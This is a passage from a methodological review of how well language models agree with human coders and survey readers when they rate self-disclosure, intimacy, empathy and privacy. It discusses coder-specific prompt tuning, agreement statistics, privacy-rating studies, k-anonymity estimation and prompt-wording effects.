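| Confession | 52.6 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
| Depth | 61.0 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| Intimacy | 52.2 | 62.3 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Mean | 58.5 | 61.5 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 71.5 |

GEPA and MIPROv2 had almost the same average and improved every property, though both improved depth by less than four points. OPRO was clearly weaker. The reason to use ReflectAgent is its list of rules, which coders can read, correct and reuse. In a research project, that is probably worth losing two points of accuracy, because someone will eventually ask why the model called a message intimate.

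### Swapping the coders

Tuning could have produced the gains in the first table by clarifying a vague codebook or by teaching the model one coder's preferences. A clearer codebook should improve the model's agreement with any careful coder, so Yuan and colleagues scored the intimacy prompt tuned on A's labels against B's labels, and the prompt tuned on B's labels against A's.

| Prompt tuned on | Accuracy against A | Accuracy against B |
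|---|---|---|
| A's labels | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| B's labels | 51.4% | 71.4% |

Each prompt scored far higher against the coder whose labels were used to tune it. The prompt tuned on A's labels beat the other by 23.8 points when scored against A, and the prompt tuned on B's labels led by 30.5 points when scored against B. If tuning had mainly clarified the codebook, the two prompts would have scored about the same.

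The same set of labels was 75% correct according to coder A and 41% correct according to a second trained coder. Many research teams have only one person label the test set. A team that had hired only coder A would have reported 75% and would have had no evidence that another trained coder would reject most of the model's labels.

No single prompt could have matched both coders on every message, because A and B agreed on 34.8% of them. One label can match both coders when they agree but only one of them when they disagree, so the best possible average accuracy for any single set of labels is 0.348 + 0.652 / 2, or about 67%. The two tuned prompts averaged 73% when each was scored against its own coder, which is above that limit if A and B disagreed as often on the test messages as they did overall.

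The team concluded that the prompts had captured how each coder interprets intimacy, but part of the pattern could come from how often each coder uses each label. If A called 80% of messages highly intimate and B only 20%, a prompt that always answered "high" would match A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time without distinguishing between messages. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always gives the same label can't get a macro-F1 above 0.5, and the prompt tuned for A reached 0.64 on the one split for which the team calculated it. Still, a chance-corrected score such as kappa would have helped to separate a coder's interpretation of intimacy from a tendency to favor one label.

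The test also used only 35 messages, all labelled by both coders, so a score of 75% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to 86%. The differences between matched and swapped prompts are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to other fields, because all the data come from one project on AI companions. They also didn't run the swapped test on level, where the coders agreed twice as often and the two prompts would probably have been more alike.

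### Expert agreement as the yardstick

Yuan and colleagues scored the model separately against each coder. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how well three experts agreed with one another and tested whether a model came close to that level of agreement. Although empathy is a property of the reply rather than the disclosure, rating it is a similar task because the annotator judges how much of a quality a short personal exchange has, with no outside fact to check the rating against.

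Kumar and colleagues chose 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Three communication scholars, all co-authors of the paper, rated these on 21 questions from four frameworks for judging empathy, using scales of three to seven points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the same conversations. The three models gave similar ratings, so the main results are for Gemini. The researchers also had ratings from crowdworkers, people recruited online with little or no training. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa.

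The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in February 2026, Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) described the models as judging empathy "almost as well as human experts".

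The medians hide large differences between questions, as these four show:

| What the annotators rated | Between experts | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

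Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to infer what the supporter meant or how the other person would feel. Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between expert-expert and expert-Gemini kappas was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for expert-crowdworker kappas. If the same pattern holds for disclosure, models should be more reliable at detecting that a message names a feeling than at judging how vulnerable the writer was in naming it.

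Gemini's poor performance on dismissive replies shows why its average agreement with experts can be misleading. The experts agreed moderately about when a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions, so the question wasn't too vague to answer, but Gemini's ratings had little in common with theirs. Anyone who used Gemini to screen supportive conversations for harm would be relying on one of its weakest judgements.

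Two features of the design favour Gemini. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts in pairs, but compared Gemini with the median of all three, which is easier to match than one person's ratings. Comparing Gemini with each expert in turn would have been fairer. Gemini also received three examples with expert scores for each dataset, while the experts got only a brief overview and the questions. "Near-expert" in this study means close to experts who hadn't trained together. Kumar and colleagues say that coders with full training would probably agree more, and they cite an alpha of 0.73 for trained annotators using another framework.

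In the paper, the experts' ratings had an average F1 of 64% on the three-point scales and 32% on the seven-point scales, largely because a longer scale offers more ways to be off by one. The paper's criticism of F1 also applies to the accuracy figures for disclosure. If the intimacy labels in the companion study form an ordered scale, as such labels usually do, 34.8% exact agreement could mean that A and B were often one step apart or often at opposite ends. A weighted kappa would distinguish these two cases, which call for different remedies.

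### Small checks against coders who had talked first

In many studies, the comparison with human coders is a brief quality check before a model labels the rest of the data. In a typical example, *A Robot That Listens* (2025), participants answered nine increasingly personal questions from a robot, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 3 for how much information, thought and feeling it disclosed. Two people also rated 54 of the answers, a tenth of the total.

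Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, used a newer model in a more casual setting. Fifty people sorted pipe fittings beside a robot arm that chatted with them. Two raters coded a tenth of the utterances as containing no, low or high disclosure, then discussed their disagreements and refined the labels. ChatGPT-5 then acted as a third rater, using the same instructions.

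Both teams report Cohen's kappa for the two people and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, for the people and the model together. With three raters, Fleiss' kappa is close to the average kappa of the three pairs. The model's average agreement with the two people is therefore roughly (3 × Fleiss' kappa − Cohen's kappa) / 2.

| Judgement | Two people | Two people and model | Model with each person (estimate) |
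|---|---|---|---|
| Information (GPT-4o) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Thoughts (GPT-4o) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Feelings (GPT-4o) | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Disclosure level (ChatGPT-5) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Much of the agreement in the group figures is between the two human coders, though the robot-listener team relied on those figures to call GPT-4o's labels reliable. GPT-4o did about as well as a person on information and clearly worse on thoughts and feelings. ChatGPT-5 shows a similar gap, although it is a later model and the conversations were only small talk. The estimates assume that both kappas cover the same items, and 54 answers are too few for precise figures.

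The gap may have more to do with the discussion than with the models. When two raters talk through their disagreements, they settle conventions, such as whether "busy week" counts as a disclosure. The model receives only the conventions they write into the instructions. Pineda and colleagues report an agreement of 0.90 between two raters after discussion. A new rater with only the written instructions might do no better than ChatGPT-5 did.

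These checks are also the closest human evidence for the larger set of labels in a 2026 manuscript by Li and colleagues, which is still under review. They had GPT-4.1 judge informational, cognitive and emotional disclosure separately in Replika conversations that users had shared. The three parts correspond closely to the information, thoughts and feelings that GPT-4o rated for the robot study, where feelings were its weakest category. *Beyond Small Talk*, which borrowed the scheme for its own depth scale, adds a reason for caution about GPT-4.1. In a test with generated messages, Microsoft's Phi-4 accepted messages meant to be the shallowest after 1.7 attempts on average, while GPT-4.1 needed 5.0. GPT-4.1 needed fewer attempts than Phi-4 for messages meant to be the deepest. It apparently detects disclosure where Phi-4 detects none. Each model judged different messages, so the test doesn't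 show how often they would disagree or which of them is closer to a trained coder.

### One answer or one answer per coder

When coders disagree, researchers can have them settle on a single label for each message (adjudication), or keep the labels separate and tune a prompt for each coder, as Yuan and colleagues did.

Adjudication is practical because most studies need a single number. If coder A marks 40% of messages as highly intimate and coder B marks 20%, a reader can't easily tell from the two figures how often people confide in chatbots. Discussion also catches plain mistakes that a model shouldn't imitate, such as a forgotten rule or a misread message. It can improve the codebook too, as Nakamura and colleagues showed when clearer definitions more than doubled the agreement among their coders. Other researchers can then apply the written rules to new data, which they couldn't do with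 one coder's unwritten judgment.

However, a single final label can hide how uncertain it was. The coder with more seniority or stamina may win the argument, and the published dataset will not show the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw a model's suggestions in subjective tasks shifted their own labels towards them. If coders see the model's draft labels while settling their differences, the model will later agree well with the final labels partly because it influenced them.

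Coder-specific labels make most sense when the disagreement is stable, meaning that each coder consistently applies a reading the other doesn't share. The swapped-coder test is evidence of stable disagreement about intimacy. Kumar and colleagues make a related point, arguing that because their experts could reasonably disagree, no one set of ratings should be treated as the truth. Keeping the labels separate also lets a team check whether a finding depends on the definition. If people send more intimate messages at night according to both A's and B's labels, the result doesn't depend on which coder's definition is used, but readers need to know if the pattern appears only with A's labels.

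The weakness of this approach is that the two coders don't represent any larger group. Coder A's labels reflect fatigue and bad guesses as well as A's considered view of intimacy, and a prompt tuned on them may reproduce all of it. A third coder would add another set of labels and another prompt, and the team would still have to choose which results to present as the main ones.

For most studies of disclosure, adjudication is the better default, provided that the coders first work independently and the team reports their agreement at that point. Coder-specific prompts could be most useful just before the coders discuss their disagreements. Because ReflectAgent writes its rules in plain language, a team could tune one prompt for each coder and compare the two lists of rules. If coder A's rules include secrets kept from family as intimate and coder B's don't mention them, the team has found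 a gap in the codebook that reading individual messages might not reveal. Yuan and colleagues haven't tested this use. Disagreements that remain after the codebook is revised are more likely to be real differences in reading, and are worth keeping as separate labels.

Even coders who agree completely with one another may rate a conversation differently from the people in it. In one of the four empathy datasets Kumar and colleagues used, the people who had shared their problems rated how understood or cared for the replies made them feel. Across six questions, the median kappa with these ratings was 0.11 for the experts and 0.33 for the untrained crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both rate generously, which would make their judgments look more alike than they are.

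## Privacy ratings compared with surveys of readers

Researchers can use a codebook to decide whether a secret kept from a sister counts as intimate, but to learn how private the message seems to people who have never read a codebook, they have to ask many ordinary readers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) collected privacy ratings of the same 250 texts from 677 people and 13 language models.

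### One scale for people and models

The texts came from ten public datasets, 25 from each. They included blog posts, emails from the energy company Enron, medical questions, posts from a mental health forum, tweets, Trustpilot and Yelp reviews, and three sets of Reddit posts, about confessions, legal problems and mental health. For seven of the datasets, the team trained a small model to guess who had written a text (or, for Trustpilot, the writer's gender), then picked texts ranging from hard to easy to guess. The sample therefore varied in how recognisable the writers were, but it may not have varied as much in sensitivity.

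People and models used the same five-point scale, shortened here:

| Rating | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | No private or sensitive information and no identifiers |
| 2 | Mostly not private | Perhaps some indirect identifiers, but mostly free of sensitive information |
| 3 | Somewhat private | Some identifiers, somewhat personal |
| 4 | Very private | Several identifiers, clearly personal |
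| 5 | Extremely private | Highly sensitive, such as direct identifiers, and clearly not for the public |

The descriptions combine sensitivity with identifiability. An anonymous post saying only that the writer has never loved their child could be rated 1 because it contains no identifiers, or 5 because many people would think it should never be public.

The participants came from 45 countries through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and more than three quarters lived in Europe or Africa. Each rated 20 texts, two from each dataset, and every text received about 55 ratings. Seven of the 13 models were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six were open models from Meta and Google with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their individual scores are now mainly of historical interest. Each model rated every text five times, and the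 team averaged the ratings.

The researchers tried two prompts. The simple one asked for any number from 1 to 5, without describing the points in between, and told the model not to explain its rating. The detailed one described the full scale and asked for reasons before the rating. Agreement among the 13 models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 with the simple prompt and 0.58 with the detailed one. This small gain could have come from the descriptions, the reasons or both. The researchers compared only the ratings from the detailed prompt with the survey, so the results don't show whether that prompt brought the models closer to people.

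### Agreement within each group

| Group | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.58 |
| Seven closed models | 0.84 |
| Six open models | 0.37 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0.98 |
| Two Claude models | 0.86 |
| Two Gemini models | 0.84 |
| Three Llama models | 0.63 |
| Three Gemma models | 0.58 |
| 677 people | 0.39 |

The low figure for open models is mostly due to model size. Alpha was 0.83 between the two largest models but only 0.13 between the two smallest. OpenAI's three models gave such similar ratings that using all three would provide hardly more evidence than using one, and any mistake they share would look like a consensus.

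Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models may be more objective than people at judging privacy, partly because the models agree with each other more than people do. But the models had an advantage, since their ratings were averaged over five runs, which removes some random variation, while each person answered once. Agreement also shows only that ratings are consistent, not that they are objective.

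Agreement within groups varied by region, with an alpha of 0.49 among North Americans, 0.45 among Europeans and 0.31 among Africans. The average rating was 2.4 in all three groups, so no group found the texts more private overall than the others. Participants with doctorates had the lowest alpha in the study, 0.22, but there were only 51 of them, or about four for each text.

The paper also gives a higher figure for agreement among people, 0.54, which the team got by calculating alpha for each pair of participants and averaging the results. They took this to mean that two people typically agree more than the whole sample does. This figure deserves less trust than the 0.39, because two participants had on average only 1.6 texts in common. For a pair who shared a single text, alpha is 0 if their ratings differ and undefined if they match. One or two texts are too few to show much about two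 people's views of privacy, and averaging thousands of such results doesn't fix the problem.

### Matching the average reader

The models agreed strongly with the average human rating of each text and much less with individual participants. Meisenbacher and colleagues concluded that models capture a general view of privacy but can't reproduce each person's own. That is probably right, though an average rating is also easier to match than one person's ratings.

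If five readers rate a post 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3, and a model that answers 3 matches it exactly. That answer differs from the individual ratings by 1.2 points on average, while the readers' ratings differ from each other by an average of 2 points. The model therefore looks perfect when compared with the mean but mediocre when compared with individual readers. The effect is stronger with 55 readers.

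In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for a newer model, Mistral Large 3, using the same 250 texts and the same survey. They also had this open model, which has 675 billion parameters, rate 200,000 other texts from the ten datasets, and trained much smaller models on those ratings. One of these, Ettin-150M, is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so people can have private text rated without sending it to an outside company.

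| Model | Alpha with the average reader | Average alpha with individual readers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.716 | 0.502 |
| Ettin-150M, trained on its ratings | 0.737 | 0.514 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.563 | 0.409 |

The small model did slightly better than the large model whose ratings it was trained on. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that training on so many ratings smoothed out random variation in the large model's answers, though they haven't tested this. A difference of 0.02 on 250 texts could also be due to chance.

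The fair way to judge the model's score of 0.716 is to compare it with people's scores, measured in the same way. Each reader's score is their agreement with the mean rating of all the other readers in the survey. The model does better than a typical reader only if the typical reader scores below 0.716.

Meisenbacher and colleagues don't report this figure, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Treat each rating as the sum of a view that all readers share and a deviation that belongs to one reader. An alpha of 0.39 then means that the shared view accounts for 39% of the variation in ratings and the deviations for 61%. Averaging 54 readers removes nearly all the deviations. If one reader's ratings have a variance of 1, the mean of the others has a variance of about 0.40. The squared difference between the two would average 0.62, compared with 1.40 for ratings paired at random:

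α = 1 − 0.62 / 1.40 = 0.56

A typical reader would probably score about 0.56 against the mean of the other readers, and Mistral Large 3 scores higher. A capable model is therefore likely to predict how private the average reader would find a text better than one person chosen at random would.

However, much of the agreement could come from recognising the type of text. People rated tweets 1.6 on average and posts on the mental health forum 3.2. By a similar rough calculation, someone who gave every text the average human rating for its dataset, without reading it, would have an alpha of around 0.7 with the mean reader. Agreement within each dataset would be a harder test, because it requires telling a painful forum post from a trivial one, and it would be more useful for anyone who studies a single forum or chatbot.

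### Testing whether a model can replace a reader

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with a left-out person into a formal test. It removes one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or the removed annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. The model passes if it matches or beats at least half the annotators, after a small allowance for being cheaper and a correction for running several tests.

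Comparing a model with each person individually works for a small team that labels everything. In the privacy survey, each person rated only 20 of the 250 texts, so few participants can be compared properly with the model this way. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation. It draws three human ratings for each text and calculates alpha, then swaps one of the three for the model's rating and recalculates alpha. After repeating this for many random samples of texts and ratings, it checks whether the swap lowers agreement by more than an allowed margin, which by default is 10% of the disagreement among the people. For the privacy survey, the margin would be 0.1 × (1 − 0.39), or about 0.06, so a model would pass if there were good evidence that replacing one reader in three doesn't push alpha below about 0.33.

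Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets, and models passed in 35.3% of cases. Choosing the best prompt for each model and dataset raised the share to 47.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. None of the datasets is about privacy, and results varied too much between datasets to assume that they apply to privacy ratings. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha among the people was 0.90, and swapping in even the best model lowered it to 0.61. But the ratings from the privacy survey are public, and its respondents agreed well enough for the test to be meaningful, so another team could run the test on those ratings.

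### Do models exaggerate privacy?

Meisenbacher and colleagues report that models tend to rate texts as more private than people do. The average rating was 2.6 for the models and 2.4 for the people, and the models chose 3 and 4 more often, while people preferred 1 and 2. The results for single models don't support such a general claim:

| Rater | All texts | Mental health forum | Reddit mental health | Tweets |
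|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Llama-3.2-1B rated almost everything as private. It gave Yelp reviews an average of 3.7, nearly as high as its average for posts on the mental health forum. Without the four open models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, the other nine average about 2.3, slightly below the human average. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are further below it. The newer Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 2.18 to 200,000 texts, a different selection from the same ten datasets.

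So the overall gap comes from small models that can barely do the task. Most models, however, did rate the mental health texts higher on average than people did. On the forum posts, 12 of the 13 models gave a higher average, and the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched people's average. On the Reddit posts about mental health, nine models were higher, one was level, and all three OpenAI models were lower.

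The better models also separate the extremes more sharply. On average, people rated posts on the mental health forum 1.6 points higher than tweets, while GPT-4o rated them 2.4 points higher. GPT-4o gave tweets the lowest possible score, whereas some participants must have found something private in them. Part of this difference between people and GPT-4o comes from the scale. It starts at 1, so a hasty or eccentric rating of a harmless tweet can only be too high, and any such rating raises the human average above the minimum.

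A researcher counting "very private" posts, those rated 4 or above, would get very different totals from different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratings for the mental health forum averaged 4.5, so most of the posts would count, while GPT-4o's averaged 3.4, so many would not. A correlation would not show this difference in averages.

### Readers with different ideas of "private"

After rating the texts, 479 participants explained how they had decided. Some looked for names, places and companies, while others considered whether a stranger could track the writer down. Some judged by topic and felt that mental health was more private than a review. Others imagined how embarrassed the writer would be if identified. One participant said they always chose "harmless" if they couldn't identify the person, whatever the text contained.

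That last rule is a reasonable reading of a scale that mentions identifiers at every level. But under it, the message about feeling relieved when a father died gets a 1, while a reader who goes by topic or embarrassment might give it a 4 or 5. This disagreement is systematic, so more ratings wouldn't resolve it. If half the readers give a post 1 and the other half give it 5, the mean is 3, and a model that answers 3 will look well aligned with people even though no reader chose that rating.

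The paper doesn't report how many participants followed each rule, but its example texts suggest that sensitivity mattered to many. Participants gave a long anonymous post about intrusive violent and sexual thoughts an average rating of 4.1. They gave an average of 3.8 to an Enron email that included the home and mobile numbers of its writer and of one named colleague. If everyone had rated by identifiability alone, the email would have scored far higher than the post.

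The models' explanations were less varied. Nearly all of them listed the sensitive and identifying details, then weighed the two against each other, following the instructions in the prompt. This approach makes the models' ratings more consistent, but a team that cares only about how intimate a disclosure is would need to remove identifiers from the scale.

Loiseau and colleagues ran their small model on 555 court documents in which experts had marked names, ages, nationalities, jobs and other identifying details. The average privacy rating fell from 3.25 to 1.39 when they masked all the marked details, even though an account of each case remained. This suggests that the model was mostly rating identifiability in this kind of text.

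As a check, they masked 30% of the words at random, and the average rating rose to 3.56. They say this is because random masking makes the text less coherent but leaves identifying details in place. That may be so, but hiding words can't reveal more about a person, so the rise is an error. Anyone using the ratings to check whether a text has been anonymised properly should be wary of this error.

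Agreement is much higher when the question is narrower. *MuPPET* (2026), a test of whether assistants keep secrets in group conversations, compared a model's and a person's judgments of whether private information had leaked in 103 samples. Kappa ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. In *PrivacyReasoner* (2026), GPT-4o sorted the privacy concerns in 100 comments from the forum Hacker News into 14 types, and its average kappa with human labels was 0.81. These checks are small, and neither involved rating a disclosure, but the high scores fit the empathy study by Kumar and colleagues, in which experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text.

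### Counting the people who fit a description

Identifiability can be calculated instead of rated by impression. The idea comes from k-anonymity, a standard for publishing databases, in which k is the number of people who share the same recorded details. The larger k is, the harder it is to tell who a record belongs to. For a post, k is the number of people who fit everything the writer has disclosed.

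Suppose someone reveals that he is a male nurse and a widower in a city of 500,000 people. If 2% of the residents are nurses, that leaves 10,000 people. If 10% of those nurses are men, 1,000 remain, and if 1% of the male nurses are widowers, there are 10:

500,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 10

Each percentage is a share of the people still left, not of the whole city. About half of all residents are men, so using 50% for the second step would give 50 people instead of 10. A language model can easily make this mistake if it just estimates each detail and multiplies.

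Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, developed a method called BRANCH that makes the model work through these dependencies. It has five main steps:

1. The model selects the disclosures for which population statistics could plausibly exist.
2. It puts them in an order that makes the shares easy to find. The percentage of tech workers who are women is easier to find than the percentage of women who work in tech.
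3. For each disclosure, it decides which of the earlier ones affect the share and ignores the rest.
4. It turns each share into a question and answers it from what it knows about the population. It splits difficult questions into parts and simplifies those it isn't confident about.
5. A program multiplies the answers.

To test the method, two annotators looked up statistics and calculated k by hand for Reddit posts and ChatGPT conversations. When they used the same procedure on 100 groups whose size was known from official records, their estimates were off by 22% on average, so their figures are a fairly reliable reference.

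With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of the reference 72.61% of the time, compared with 59.13% when the researchers prompted the same model to reason step by step without BRANCH. The advantage was greatest for posts with four or more disclosures, where BRANCH was right 74% of the time and ordinary step-by-step reasoning was right 55% of the time. In one error without BRANCH, o3-mini used 10% as the share of people with social anxiety, although the writer had also said they were autistic, and the share among autistic people is about 50%.

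A factor of five is a wide margin. If the true number is 10, any estimate from 2 to 50 counts as correct, and a person might feel very differently about being one of 2 than about being one of 50. But the reference values ranged from 1 to 56 million, so BRANCH at least puts most posts in roughly the right range. It also made fewer dangerous mistakes, with 12% of its estimates far too high, compared with 28% for ordinary reasoning. Such estimates make a post look safer than it is. In the worst example, o3-mini without BRANCH estimated that 2.5 million people fitted a post that described only one.

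The accuracy figures don't include errors in finding disclosures, because the researchers gave every model the correct list. In real use, a model would have to find the disclosures itself, and any it missed would make k too large. Running the whole method several times can help identify unreliable estimates. When GPT-4o's five estimates for a post were close together, their average was within the accepted range 86% of the time, compared with 49% when they varied a lot.

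For a given k, whether someone can identify the writer also depends on what they already know. A k of 1 means that someone who knew all the disclosed facts, such as a friend or colleague, could recognise the writer, but a stranger with a search engine might not be able to.

People can follow a calculation more easily than a rating. A writer who sees the number of matching people fall from 1,000 to 10 at the word "widower" knows what to remove, whereas a score of 4 out of 5 gives little guidance. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, asked 44 Reddit users to complete comic strips in which a character sees such an estimate before posting. In 79 of the 132 stories, the character edited the post and avoided being identified. These are imagined reactions, and people may be less careful with their own posts. The participants also thought that users would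 need more than the number, and the team recommends explaining how the estimate was reached and suggesting safer wording.

### Using the count to rewrite queries

*Beyond Direct Identifiers* uses the estimate in a system for query delegation. A small model on the user's own computer rewrites a question to remove private details, sends the new version to a stronger model elsewhere, and adapts the reply for the user. Earlier systems concentrated on names, addresses and other explicit identifiers. The paper adds k so that the small model is also rewarded for making the user harder to single out.

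Researchers took 166 real queries containing disclosures from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Because BRANCH is expensive to run, they used a simplified version in which GPT-5-mini supplied the statistics. They converted k to a logarithmic score, with 10 people scoring about 0.12, 100,000 about 0.58, and 400 million (their figure for the number of English speakers) scoring 1.

Their check of this estimator was weak. In a separate set of queries, k tended to be lower for queries with more identifying details (correlation −0.40). But the estimator calculates k from the details it finds, so this correlation would appear even if its percentages were badly wrong. The team acknowledges this and says that nobody has calibrated the estimates against real population figures.

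Optimising the small models' prompts improved the quality of the replies for five of the six models. Leakage of explicit personal details, which wasn't part of the target, fell for two models and rose for four. In the best case it fell from 29% to 11%, and in the worst it rose from 35% to 67%. The k scores hardly changed. Five of the six models already scored above 93 out of 100 before optimisation, which left little room for improvement, so in practice the target mostly rewarded better replies.

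The high scores may partly result from a default setting. If the estimator finds nothing it can count, it treats all 400 million English speakers as possible matches for the user. Its instructions also exclude feelings and opinions that have no official statistics. The confession about being relieved when a father died would therefore get a nearly perfect score, while the owner of the only bakery in Little Marden should get one close to 0. These scores are correct for identifiability, but a system that relied on k alone would pass the confession on word for word.

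## Effects of the prompt, the model and the kind of text

A score for a model's agreement with people applies only to the model, prompt and kind of text tested. When Yuan and colleagues tuned CALICO's prompts to one coder's labels, average accuracy rose by 13 points with the same model. Smaller choices also matter, such as how a researcher phrases an instruction or whether the model sees the previous message.

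### A four-part procedure for interviews

*CARE-SD*, the most detailed comparison of prompts for finding self-disclosure, uses 82 interviews about security and privacy in workplaces with game-like rewards. Two reviewers marked all 1,482 answers for three kinds of disclosure, which could overlap: an incident the person had experienced, something they did or failed to do to protect themselves, and a personal worry. Their kappas before discussion were 0.90, 0.86 and 0.88. This agreement is far higher than most coders reach on intimacy, probably because these labels record what an answer is about rather than how deep the disclosure is.

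The team tested three open models small enough to run on a laptop, so that the transcripts could stay with the researchers. Each model labelled the same answers under four procedures. The direct prompt gave only instructions, the few-shot prompt added labelled examples, and the step-by-step prompt asked the model to reason before answering. The fourth procedure, CARE-SD itself, splits the work between the model and an ordinary program:

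1. **Select context.** The program cuts long transcripts into overlapping windows and shows the model an answer with the interviewer's question. It adds the two previous questions and answers if it finds a cue such as "yes" or "that", or if the model's output fails a later check.
2. **Detect, then classify.** The model decides whether the person disclosed anything, leaving out general remarks and hypothetical statements. Only then does it decide which of the three kinds apply.
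3. **Demand a quotation.** For each kind, the model copies out the supporting words and adds a short explanation. The program checks that the words really occur in the answer, and allows one more attempt if they don't.
4. **Reconcile windows.** The program merges the results from overlapping windows into one record per answer.

The table gives macro-F1 over the three kinds of disclosure, measured on 229 answers from 12 interviews set aside for testing.

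| Model | Direct | Few-shot | Step-by-step | CARE-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

DeBERTa, an older type of model that the team fine-tuned on labelled answers, scored 0.79. The larger Llama model scored 0.80 with only a direct prompt, and all three models beat DeBERTa with the full procedure.

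The team also scored simple detection, which means judging whether an answer contains any disclosure. Llama 3B scored 0.84 with the direct prompt and 0.90 with CARE-SD. About three quarters of the test answers contained a disclosure, so a program that labelled every answer a disclosure would score 0.86. None of the three simpler prompts beat that score. The macro-F1 scores are more informative, since the same program would get only 0.55.

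Two reviewers who didn't know which model had written an explanation also checked its factual claims against the transcript. For Llama 3B, the share of claims with no support fell from 15% under the direct prompt to 6% under CARE-SD, a drop of 60%. To see which steps mattered, the team removed them one at a time:

| Llama 3B with | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 0.88 | 6% |
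| No context selection | 0.84 | 11% |
| No separate detection step | 0.83 | 12% |
| No quotation check | 0.85 | 15% |
| No merging of windows | 0.86 | 9% |

Without the quotation check, unsupported claims returned to the level of the direct prompt, although the labels were still better than the direct prompt's. The losses in macro-F1 add up to 14 points, while the whole procedure gained only 8 over the direct prompt. This suggests that the steps depend on one another. For example, a failed quotation check is one reason the program supplies more context, so removing the check also weakens the first step.

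The quotation check doesn't catch cases where a model mistakes a hypothetical for a real event. For example, a model could exactly quote someone saying, "If a colleague stole my laptop, I'd report it the same day," and still record that the theft happened.

All of these differences are uncertain. The team couldn't calculate confidence intervals because it lacked answer-by-answer records, and it doesn't give the number of claims behind the 15% and the 6%. If the 229 answers were independent, an accuracy of 88% would have a margin of error of about four points either way. They came from the same 12 people, so they aren't independent and the real margin is wider. Chance could therefore explain most of the differences between the single steps. The gain over the direct prompt is easier to believe because it is larger and appears in all three models.

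With the full procedure, models of 8, 20 and 32 billion parameters scored between 0.87 and 0.89, so size made little difference. The team presents this as a small model matching a much larger one. Determining whether the procedure makes up for size would also require the large models' scores with a direct prompt.

### Rewording the question

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, measured how much a prompt's wording matters when its meaning stays the same. He wrote 20 versions of one prompt, ten formal and ten conversational, and had models sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. He set the models' temperature (the amount of random variation in their answers) to zero.

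Across prompts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini did best with instructions to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer, and worst with a question about what kind of answer someone would be expecting. Few researchers would expect the choice between those two wordings to matter much. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may vary less with the prompt, but Liu's task was also easier than rating intimacy because each question has a reasonably clear type.

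The models were much more consistent when they graded the truth of political statements. Liu attributes this to factual knowledge anchoring their answers. The scoring may also have helped, because two prompts that produced neighbouring grades, such as "true" and "mostly true", counted as nearly agreeing, while two that produced different question types counted as completely disagreeing.

Liu addresses this by running several prompts and taking the most common label. With ten prompts, mean accuracy on the question task rose by about 9%, and the variation in agreement between runs fell by 90%. This removes the quirks of any one phrasing, but if all ten prompts ask for "intimate" messages without defining the word, the labels will be stable and still depend on the model's default definition of intimacy.

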